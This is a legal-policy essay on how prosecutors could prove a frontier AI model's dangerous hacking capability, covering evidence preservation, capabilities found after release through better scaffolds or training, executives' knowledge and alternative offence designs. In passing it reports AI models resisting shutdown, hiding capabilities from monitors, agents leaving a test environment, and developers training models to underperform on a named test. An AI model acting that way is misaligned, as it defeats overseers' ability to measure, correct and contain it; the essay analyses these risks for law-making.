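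In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a boy who had been sexually assaulted, so later tests could not identify the attacker. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood went to prison, and in 2000 a newer DNA test on the remaining evidence cleared him. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), the Court held that the bad-faith rule applies even if the defendant had asked for the evidence before the police destroyed it. Several states give defendants more protection under their own constitutions.

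If CAISI deleted its copy of a model because its agreement with the developer required it to, that would almost certainly not be bad faith. If a private company withdrew the model for commercial reasons, due process probably would not apply, because the government would not have destroyed anything. The defence could still tell the jury that nobody can now check the result, and ask the judge to exclude the result as unreliable under Rule 702. Under *R (Ebrahim) v Feltham Magistrates' Court* (2001), English courts stop a trial over lost evidence only if the trial can't be fair or the authorities have behaved very badly.

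A developer that deletes its own model to obstruct a federal investigation takes a much greater risk, because destroying records for that purpose carries up to 20 years in prison.

### Keeping a sample of the model

Food and drug law protects the accused better. Under 21 U.S.C. 372(b), when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects a sample for analysis, it must give part of it on request to the owner or anyone named on the label. FDA regulations generally require inspectors to collect at least twice as much as the analysis needs, except in cases such as when the extra amount would cost too much. In *Triangle Candy Co. v. United States* (1944), a federal appeals court reversed convictions over contaminated candy because government analysts had used up samples, leaving the company nothing to test.

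English food inspectors normally divide a sample into three parts: one for the official analyst, one for the business, and one for the Government Chemist to test if the first two results conflict. In English drink-driving cases, the prosecution can't use the analysis of a blood specimen if the driver asked for part of the specimen and didn't get it.

A similar rule would be easier to apply to AI models in one way, because a test doesn't use up the model and a copy is identical to the original. The testers could publish a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes, so that both sides could later confirm they had the same version. The sample would have to include the filters, settings, scaffold and grader as well as the weights.

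But a stolen copy of a dangerous model, unlike a stolen vial of blood, could do the harm that the law is meant to prevent. So instead of part of the sample, the defendant should usually get a fixed amount of time on a sealed copy, with enough computing power to repeat the decisive tests. An independent body could hold the copy and run a third test if the first two disagreed. An institute that tests a model through the developer's service never has a copy, so the law would have to make the developer keep one. The law should also give individual defendants access, since a former executive neither owns the model nor is named on its label.

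The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require companies to preserve forensic records, but only after the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that a "covered incident" has happened and orders the company to act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news report on Lieu's website, lists weights and telemetry (data about how the system ran) among these records. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day.

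The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a test showing that a model could write a dangerous virus would not trigger the duty. Even the Hugging Face incident, which preceded the bill by days, might not trigger it, because it began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it doesn't define "other structured testing".

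Even after a covered incident, the bill would do only part of what a defendant needs. It would preserve the model's weights, but it sets no period for keeping them and doesn't mention the scaffold, the filters or the test questions. It also gives defendants no access to the weights, so a former executive would still need a subpoena to get them.

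## What happens when the capability is found only after release?

Testers who have a preserved copy of a model can examine it years after its release, with methods that didn't exist then. If they find a dangerous capability that earlier tests missed, the prosecutor could charge the developer with releasing the model, or only with supplying it after the discovery. A charge over the release is much harder to prove, because it depends on what the model could do and what the developer knew at the time. Lawyers on both sides would have to argue from cases about guns, drugs and food.

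### Did the model have the capability on release day?

The answer depends on why the capability came to light late.

| What happened | Did the model have the capability on release day? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The testers missed it | Yes | A rerun on the preserved model, using only methods from before the release |
| Somebody later wrote a better prompt or scaffold | Probably, unless the scaffold does most of the work | Runs with parts of the scaffold removed, or with a weaker model |
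| Somebody else trained the model further | Only if the training drew out an ability the model already had | The training data, and how much of it the model needed |
| The developer changed the model | Not necessarily | Tests of both versions, and the company's update records |

Testers can miss a capability by stopping too early. They normally limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, and until recently a higher limit rarely changed the result. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the British institute AISI, reports that newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual limit. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a large developer could hardly claim that such runs were too expensive.

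The position is less clear when the improvement comes from a scaffold. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, OpenAI rated the model's hacking skill as similar to o3's and reported that it couldn't complete any practice-network scenario unaided. Irregular, which also tested it, concluded that it was not yet a dependable offensive tool. Within days, the security company XBOW had put GPT-5 into its hacking platform. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that the platform scored 79% on XBOW's own benchmark with GPT-5, compared with 55% with earlier models. XBOW sells the platform, and these figures don't show how GPT-5 would have done without it. But XBOW was already using the platform before it tried GPT-5, so the two could have been combined on release day, although OpenAI's tests had not included that combination.

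Most of a system's capability can also come from the scaffold rather than the model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built a system around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted. When the researchers removed the parts they had written by hand, such as a collection of ready-made attacks, the model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. If a prosecutor relied on the full system's result, the defence would ask for the same comparison.

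*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes another comparison, which keeps the model fixed and measures how often the original and improved scaffolds solve a task at least once in repeated attempts. If the original scaffold succeeds in three attempts out of 100, the new one has probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the original never succeeds, the prosecutor has a weaker case that the ability was there from the start.

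Further training raises the same problem. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried five ways an attacker could improve an agent built on an open-weight model. In one, they trained the model on its own successful solutions to practice tasks. With a budget of eight hours on one high-end chip, they raised the agent's score on hacking tasks from a high-school contest by more than 40% relative to the baseline. They allowed no outside information or stronger model, so the improvement is fairly good evidence of what the original model could become by itself. Training it on a stronger model's answers would have produced much weaker evidence.

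Developers who publish a model's weights know that strangers will retrain it. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that release tests should cover a reasonable range of ways malicious people could modify the model. OpenAI used its own advanced training software to make a harmful copy of gpt-oss, and the copy still stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger level. If somebody later made gpt-oss dangerous by training it on a large new collection of examples, that test would be strong evidence in OpenAI's defence.

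When the developer changes the model, each version needs its own assessment. The first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version did so in six of ten, and also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some early comparisons used an internal version that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. If tests of an unfinished version find no dangerous capability, that is therefore weak evidence about the released model. Nor can a prosecutor use an updated version's success to prove what the earlier version could do.

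### How large have later gains been?

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or picking the best of many answers. It compares them by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power the model's training would have needed to reach the same score without the technique. The gain was more than 5 for most of the techniques and more than 20 for some. Any extra training typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. The individual estimates are rough because they rely on figures published by other researchers, who may have favoured benchmarks where a technique did well.

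In more recent studies, the effect of the scaffold varies a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, gives software-engineering scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, having predicted that scaffolds would matter less as models improved. Instead, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

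People can now automate the search for a better scaffold, too. *HarnessFlow* (2026) describes a program that tries changes to a scaffold and keeps those that raise the score. Across six benchmarks, its scaffolds beat a plain one by an average of 10.89 percentage points. The method needs tasks that a program can mark, which include many kinds of hacking.

The security researcher Niels Provos used a new workflow to look for software flaws using models already on sale. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), which reprints his account, describes previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 found a flaw that had been in one library for 18 years. An investigation cost about $30 with one Claude model and $150 with another. Provos guided the models by hand in some of the work, particularly when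 confirming how serious a flaw was, so the results were not due to the models alone.

Later tests don't always reveal more. METR (2026) used new tasks and new testing software to re-estimate the length of the tasks that 14 models could complete. The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error. A defendant could cite this to show that a competent assessment may remain accurate, while a prosecutor could cite Provos to show how much such an assessment may miss.

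### Testing last year's model with this year's methods

After Anthropic publicised flaws that Mythos Preview had found, other companies tested whether weaker models could have found them. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tried detected the best-known flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* shows that results depend heavily on what the models are given. When existing models had a whole file of code to search, none correctly identified a flaw that Mythos had found. None found it reliably even when shown only the faulty function. They succeeded reliably after receiving a precise description of how the flaw worked, which in Semgrep's view is what AISLE had provided. Both companies sell security products, but Semgrep's objection is a good one, because somebody who already knows the flaw can easily design a test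 that an old model will pass.

Jurors have the same difficulty. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, about three-quarters of the people asked in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a precaution. Most of those who were told that the flood had happened judged it negligent not to have taken the precaution, and warning them about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

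Here is a made-up example. A statute bans supplying a model that can complete 20% of a specified set of hacking tasks. In February 2027 a company tests its model, which completes 5 of 100 tasks, and on 1 March it releases the model. A researcher publishes a better scaffold in September. In March 2028 a government institute tests the preserved model with that scaffold and a much higher token limit, and it completes 30 tasks. The institute then separates the two changes:

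| Scaffold | Tokens per attempt | Tasks completed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Available in February 2027 | 2 million | 5 |
| Available in February 2027 | 50 million | 12 |
| Published in September 2027 | 2 million | 13 |
| Published in September 2027 | 50 million | 30 |

The last row is good evidence that the model was over the limit in March 2028. But even by spending more on its own test in February 2027, the company could have reached only 12%, and the top of the 95% interval for that score (about 7% to 19.8%) is just below the limit. If "can" covers only what the methods of the time could get the model to do, the release was probably lawful. If it covers anything that anyone might ever get the model to do, the release was illegal from the first day, though nobody could have known. If the second row had shown 28 tasks, for example, the prosecutor could fairly argue that the model was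 over the limit all along and that the company had stopped testing too soon. AISI considers a change of that size possible, and its example is a model whose score rises from 5% to 30% when its token limit is raised from 2 million to 50 million.

If the old model can search the internet during such a test in 2028, it may find solutions that people published after its release, so the testers should block its access or restrict it to an archive from the time of its release. They should also use dated copies of the old scaffolds. The prosecutor might still argue that the September scaffold was so simple that any competent engineer could have written it in February. Some good scaffolds are short, but people who have read one can easily underestimate how hard it was to think of.

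### What must the defendant have known?

In *Staples*, the Supreme Court required the government to prove that the owner knew what his rifle could do. The Court worried that, on the government's theory, someone who inherited a gun and left it untouched in the attic could go to prison if it turned out to be automatic. A developer whose model turns out to have a capability the developer didn't know about is in a similar position, although developers are much better able to examine their models than most people are to examine a gun.

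The prosecutor would prefer to compare the model to a hand grenade. In *Freed*, the Supreme Court did not require proof that the defendant knew his grenades were unregistered, because nobody would expect possessing grenades to be innocent. But Freed knew he had grenades, while an executive who knows the company has a powerful model may not know it has the specific capability the statute forbids.

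In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what a defendant must know when the law defines a forbidden thing by its properties. Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", synthetic stimulants that prosecutors treated as analogues of listed drugs. The Court held that the government had to prove either that he knew the drugs were controlled, even if he didn't know which drugs they were, or that he knew the features that made them analogues, even if he didn't know the law. It said prosecutors could use indirect evidence of this knowledge, such as a defendant's efforts to conceal the business. By analogy, an executive who knew that a model could write working viruses could be guilty without having read the statute.

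The defendant must also have had the required state of mind at the time of the forbidden act. In the made-up example, an email from March 2028 about the 30 completed tasks would not prove what anyone knew in March 2027.

If recklessness is enough, as in the American superintelligence bill, the prosecutor would look for earlier warnings, which developers often provide. De Moor and Ziegler quote OpenAI acknowledging that its GPT-5 results were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds could raise them. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports a similar statement about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI thought might pose unforeseen risks if people combined it with other tools. General warnings like these shouldn't be enough on their own, because they apply to nearly every model and would make nearly every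 release reckless. A prosecutor would need something more specific, such as an engineer's estimate that a slightly better scaffold would take this model over the limit. Davidson and his colleagues recommended that developers keep a safety buffer by adding precautions well before a model reaches a dangerous score. A company that had left a sensible buffer would have a good answer to a charge of recklessness.

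English courts have been stricter about weapons. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had a stun gun they said they thought was a torch. The Court of Appeal held that such a mistake would be no defence, because possessing a prohibited weapon was a strict liability offence. Parliament could create a similar offence for AI models, but it would have to make its intention clear to overcome the usual presumption against strict liability.

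### Executives who did not know

Under American food and drug law, a manager can sometimes be convicted of a violation he did not know about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had a responsible share in the shipments.

John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration told him about rats in the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and in January 1972 it told him about a similar problem in Baltimore. Inspectors returned to Baltimore in March and still found evidence of rodents. Park said he had passed the problem to capable subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and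 had failed to do so. Prosecutors could use the Philadelphia warning to show that he had reason to know his subordinates' system wasn't working.

An AI executive could face the same argument. If outsiders had found serious capabilities in the company's previous two models soon after release, the executive would have had little reason to trust the same testing team with the third.

The Court left a defence for managers who were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The defendant has to produce some evidence of this, but the government must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The law requires great vigilance but not what is "objectively impossible". In the made-up example, the executive could argue that nobody could have found the capability with the methods available in February 2027. That defence would fail if a higher token limit would have been enough to find it.

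Courts are unlikely to apply *Park* to an AI offence unless the statute clearly requires it. Park was fined $250, and a first offence like his carries at most a year in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although one judge dissented. A 20-year sentence would be far more severe than these penalties.

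### Supplying the model after a warning

Once somebody has shown the developer what the model can do, the prosecutor no longer needs to prove what anyone knew at launch. Each new sale or online session could be a fresh act of supply, and American courts generally treat possession as a continuing offence that lasts as long as the defendant keeps the item. But in *Toussie v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that failing to register for the draft was not a continuing offence, because neither the statute's wording nor the nature of the crime clearly required it. If the AI offence were "releasing" a dangerous model, the defence could argue that any crime ended on launch day.

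A warning also has to be credible enough that the defendant knows about the capability or is reckless in continuing to supply the model. A repeatable demonstration with full logs would normally be enough, but an anonymous claim on social media would not. The company should have a reasonable time to check the warning, and could restrict access while it does.

A US government order in June 2026 shows why a warning may not settle the matter. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models but called the order disproportionate. The security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of the research behind the order and found no risk that other public models didn't also present. If Anthropic had kept supplying the models and a capability offence had been in force, a sincere belief that the researchers were wrong could have been a defence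 to a charge that required knowledge. It would have been a weaker defence to a charge of recklessness, because the warning would have made the risk obvious.

Supply can also become lawful again. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Riegler and colleagues add that CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before the government lifted the remaining restrictions. Evidence that officials had approved a repaired product would help a company that then put it back on sale.

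A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes, however, that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor or withdraw it. An executive could therefore claim to have no control over copies on other people's computers, but could not claim this about the download page on the company's own website.

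### Can prosecutors use a later safety fix?

A company that adds a filter after discovering a dangerous capability may worry that jurors will see the filter as an admission of fault. If the filter would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars its use to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a product defect or a need for a warning. The rule encourages people to make things safer.

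Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which restricts evidence of later safety measures, may not protect a company charged with a capability offence. The rule's wording isn't limited to civil cases, but lawyers rarely invoke it in criminal ones. It also refers to an earlier "injury or harm", and a capability offence may involve neither. The company could argue that the rule's purpose applies equally, but a judge who followed the text might admit the evidence. The company would then have to ask the judge to exclude it under Rule 403 as unfairly prejudicial.

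Even where Rule 407 applies, a prosecutor can use a later measure for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. For example, if an executive claimed to have been unable to restrict the model, the prosecutor could offer evidence that the company restricted it the following week. Many courts also refuse to apply the rule to measures that the government compelled, so Anthropic's decision to disable Fable and Mythos would get less protection than a filter it added voluntarily.

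The rule generally doesn't cover investigations either. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of a stress test that a manufacturer ran after a crash, because the test was not a remedy. A prosecutor could probably use a company's later assessment too, even if the judge excluded evidence of the filter that the company added as a result.

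### Latent capability and fair notice

The best argument for convicting on a latent capability is that the danger exists whether or not anyone has noticed it. Developers choose when to release a model, profit from it and know that later techniques usually improve it. If courts counted only the capabilities developers had found, developers would have even more reason to test less.

The Future of Life Institute's model law, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, follows roughly this approach, though only for civil claims. It measures a model's range of abilities by what the model can do "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". Though fairly strict, the proposal still gives some weight to what people could have known. It makes an exception for harm that results from another person's alteration if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change, and it requires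 courts to consider the state of the art at the time of the developer's conduct.

Criminal law normally requires more. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had broken a Los Angeles law requiring people with felony convictions to register with the police. She had no reason to know of the duty, and the Court held that she needed notice and a chance to comply. An AI developer differs from Lambert in knowing that AI laws exist, but that knowledge is little help if the developer can't discover that its model breaks them. The phrase "can easily be modified" in Sanders and Casar's summary adds to the problem. If a stranger publishes a program that makes a difficult modification easy, a lawful model would become illegal without the developer changing it.

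The prosecutor could reply that people often have to judge how close they are to a legal limit. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that competition law was too vague, noting that criminal liability often depends on correctly estimating how a jury will judge a matter of degree. By this reasoning, a developer who releases a model just below a limit takes a known risk. However, a driver close to the speed limit can check the speedometer, whereas a developer can't use the studies of scaffolds to predict whether next year's methods will add one percentage point or 20.

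The fairest approach is to convict over the release only if methods reasonably available at the time would have revealed the capability and the defendant had the required state of mind. The developer would still be responsible for what it supplied after a credible warning. This works reasonably well for models on a company's own servers, but leaves a gap for open-weight models, because the developer's most important act, releasing the weights, comes before the warning. That gap is a good reason to expect more testing before an open-weight release, including attempts to retrain the model for harm, but it doesn't justify punishing someone for failing to use a technique that nobody had invented.

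## Would a differently written offence be easier to prove?

Most of the disputes described so far arise because the prosecutor has to prove what a model can do. A legislature could instead define the offence by some other fact, such as a score on a named test or disobedience of an official order. Convictions would usually be easier to obtain, but the defendant would lose an argument or a protection that an ordinary capability offence allows.

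The five designs below are easiest to compare on one set of made-up facts. In April a company tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks. The model completes 48 with a standard public scaffold and 56 with a better one written by the company's engineers. The company's danger threshold is 50. It publishes only the lower score and releases the model on 1 May. On 10 June a government institute reports that the model completed 71 tasks with the institute's scaffold, and concludes that the model could shut down a hospital's network. Two days later the Commerce Secretary orders the company to stop supplying the model. The executives think the institute is wrong and keep the model online for four more days. During that time a customer uses it to attack a hospital, causing $3 million of damage.

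| What the offence punishes | What the prosecutor must prove | What the defendant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a model that exceeds a set score on a named test | The score | The argument that the score doesn't measure danger |
| Releasing a model without a required assessment or against an order | The missing assessment, or the order and the disobedience | A jury's decision on whether the model was dangerous |
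| Giving false test results or withholding results | The true results, and that the defendant knew the report was misleading | The argument that the model was harmless |
| Harm caused by an AI system | The harm and its cause | The benefit of the doubt about precautions |
| Supplying a dangerous model, with danger presumed after an official finding | The finding and the supply | The benefit of the doubt about the capability |

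### A score on a named test

A statute could ban supplying a model that completes an average of more than 50 tasks over ten runs of version 2 of a named test, using a named scaffold. Britain took a similar approach to drink-driving in 1967, when it made it an offence to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. To convict a driver of that offence, prosecutors don't have to prove that the driver was unfit to drive.

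The jury would hear no argument about whether the tasks resemble a real hospital or whether 50 is the right limit, because the legislature would have decided both. Most arguments about chance would also disappear, since the offence would be defined by the average of those ten runs. A developer could run the test before release, so the law would give fair notice. The defence could still dispute the marking, or claim that the testers had used a different version of the model.

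On the made-up facts, though, the company would probably be acquitted. If the ten runs average about 48, the model is lawful, and the scores of 56 and 71 don't count because they come from other scaffolds. Naming the scaffold in the offence ends the dispute about elicitation, but here it does so by excluding the best evidence of what the model can do.

Developers would also have a reason to train the model to do badly on the test, whereas drivers have no comparable way to disguise the alcohol in their blood. A developer could teach the model to fail tasks that look like the named ones while leaving it able to attack similar software elsewhere. The password experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues show that training can hide a skill in this way.

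Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test, turned the pollution controls fully on during it, and reduced them on the road. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Prosecutors relied largely on the deception, so a law that names a test would probably need a separate offence of cheating on it.

A harmless model could also become illegal by memorising enough answers, because people will discuss the test's tasks online once a statute names it. Keeping the tasks secret would help, but developers would then need an official laboratory where they could check a model before release.

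The test would also go out of date. Congress could let an agency replace the test, as it lets officials add drugs to the list of controlled drugs. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to ban a drug temporarily, partly because Congress had set limits on that power. A new version of the test could not make an earlier release a crime, but it could apply to later sales.

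### Releasing a model without approval or against an order

Shipping a new drug that the FDA has not approved is a federal crime, even if the drug is harmless. Three federal bills would bring parts of this approach to AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

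MONITOR, which Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would be the simplest rule for a prosecutor to work with, because a company either has approval or doesn't. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government evaluators.

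Most of the known penalties are civil. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says SAFE has "civil penalties for violations". Hashim and colleagues mention no prison sentences in any of the three bills, but a lawyer would need to check the full texts, particularly MONITOR's.

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, does contain a criminal penalty. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) set out these penalties:

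| Breach | Civil penalty | Criminal? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a large developer's model without a current disclosure statement, or filing a false one | $10,000 a day | No |
| Breaking the rules on safety frameworks, audits, transparency reports or incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No |
| Breaking the rules on independent verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day | No |
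| Disobeying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Yes, if wilful |

"No" means the bill itself creates no crime, though other laws may apply. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of the revised version on 19 November and promised the full text later, so these penalties may change.

The difference matters because civil cases have a lower standard of proof. A company facing a penalty of $10 million a day might argue that it is really criminal punishment, but in *Hudson v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court required "the clearest proof" before it would override a legislature's civil label.

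In the made-up case, the executives' offence under the July bill would be disobeying the order. The prosecutor would prove that the order existed, that the executives had read it, and that they deliberately kept the model online, so the jury would not have to decide what the model could do. The executives' belief that the institute was wrong would hardly help them, because "wilful" in American criminal law usually means that the defendants knew they were breaking the law, and they would have known that from the order.

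That dispute would move to an earlier hearing. The July bill would allow an order only if the Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington. But the summary includes no requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, and agencies ordinarily need to show only that a fact is more likely than not.

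The executives might not be allowed to argue at their trial that the order was unjustified. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat dealers who had charged more than wartime price controls allowed. They could not challenge the controls at trial because Congress had provided a separate procedure for that, which they hadn't used. But under *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), an immigration case, an official decision can serve as an element of a crime only if the defendant had some meaningful chance of judicial review. The two days between the institute's report and the order would not be a problem if the company could get a prompt hearing afterwards. If it could not, the prosecution's case would be weaker.

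In England, *Boddington v British Transport Police* (1998) confirmed that defendants can usually argue that the rule they are accused of breaking was unlawful. But in *R v Wicks* (1997), the House of Lords did not let a man challenge a planning notice at his trial, because planning law had its own system of appeals. An AI statute with a proper appeal could also prevent defendants from raising such challenges at trial.

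An order is probably the fairest of the five bases for a conviction. It identifies the model and specifies what the company must do, and a company that disagrees can obey while it appeals. But officials may make a poor decision or favour some companies over others, and the jury will have no power to correct them. Orders also do little about a person who builds a model at home, because officials have to know about a model before they can restrict it.

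A charge of releasing the model without an assessment would be harder to bring on these facts, because the company did test it. The prosecutor would have to show that the test fell below the required standard, which would reopen much of the argument about elicitation. The July bill requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. That definition is nearly circular, so a case about an update would depend on the criteria that officials wrote later.

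### False and withheld results

The July bill would require a developer to publish the results of each catastrophic risk assessment it carried out under its own safety framework. It would forbid the developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The bill punishes such a statement only with a civil penalty, but lying to the federal government is already a crime. Section 1001 of Title 18 covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement on a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

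Here the prosecutor would need to prove that the model scored 56, that somebody knew it, and that leaving the score out was deceptive. It would no longer matter whether the model could damage a hospital. A company that believed the score and hid it might be guilty even if the score was wrong because the marking program had passed failed attempts.

The company would reply that the second run was an engineering experiment, not an assessment under its framework. It could add that 48 accurately reported the result of the first run. The first reply is strong if engineers often tried new scaffolds and nobody used the scores to decide on release, but weak if the company called the run a safety test until the result came in. The prosecutor would want the emails from that week because they could show how the company described the run at the time.

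The jury would also have to decide whether the missing score was important enough to be material. Michael Gaudin was charged with making false statements on federal housing-loan forms, and the trial judge told the jury that the statements were material. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this violated his rights, because materiality was an element of the offence and the jury must decide every element. A judge in the AI case therefore could not tell jurors that a score above the company's own threshold was automatically material. Under the same rule, a judge in a named-test case could not tell them that the model had scored more than 50.

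Proving what one person knew can be hard even when their employer admits deception. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived aviation regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. Prosecutors then charged one of them, Mark Forkner, with fraud, and a Texas jury acquitted him.

This design burdens an honest defendant less than the other four. The accused doesn't have to prove anything, and a company can avoid liability by publishing all its scores. But the design doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, so a company that published the 56 could still release its model. The law would also have to require testing, or companies could avoid liability by having no results to report.

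### Harm, with a defence of reasonable precautions

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes an offence based on damage instead of capability. His main example is the Hugging Face incident. He argues that a person who did what the agents did would have committed crimes, but corporate criminal law requires a human with a guilty mind. His offence would avoid that problem by making liability depend on whether the company had done enough to prevent the harm.

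The prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute, and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

Slabe bases his proposal on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If a person associated with a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The section took effect in September 2025, and the penalty is an unlimited fine. Under section 199 the prosecutor must first prove that somebody committed a crime. Slabe would have the prosecutor prove the harm instead, because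 an AI system has no state of mind to prove. The prosecutor would then not need to find the equivalent of criminal intent among the roughly 700 agents that, by the count he cites, took part in the attack.

For a company, the result of such a trial may depend on fairly ordinary evidence about policies and training. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, of a similar offence under the Bribery Act 2010. The firm had reported the bribes itself, but the jury rejected its argument that its controls were adequate for its size.

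In the made-up case, the model had already helped attack a hospital, so nobody would need a laboratory test to show that it could. The main dispute would be about causation. Slabe's first element covers harm that a system "caused", but his defence also refers to "materially assisting or encouraging" harm, and elsewhere he writes of harm to which the system materially contributed. A prosecutor would much prefer the wider wording. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a drug dealer's longer sentence for a death that "results from" a drug normally requires proof that the user would have lived without it. By analogy, the company could argue that a skilled customer would have broken into the hospital anyway, perhaps with a rival's model. The court would then have to consider uplift after all, but for one customer instead of novices in general.

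Causation might be harder to prove under English law. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a syringe of heroin had not caused the death of an informed adult who chose to inject it. A customer who deliberately attacks a hospital has also made a free choice. Slabe's wording fits AI agents that act on their own much better than it fits AI that a criminal uses as a tool.

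The company's tests would still matter to its defence. It would have to explain why it released a model that had crossed the danger threshold it had set, and why it ignored the order. Slabe expects a prosecution to become "a trial of the safeguards". Safeguards are more familiar to jurors than the meaning of a benchmark, and the company has most of the evidence about them.

The US Constitution probably allows this division of the burden. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that let a defendant reduce murder to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. The prosecutor still had to prove every element of murder, and this defence didn't contradict any of them. Two years earlier, in *Mullaney v. Wilbur*, the Court had rejected a Maine rule that made a defendant disprove malice, which the state's law treated as part of murder.

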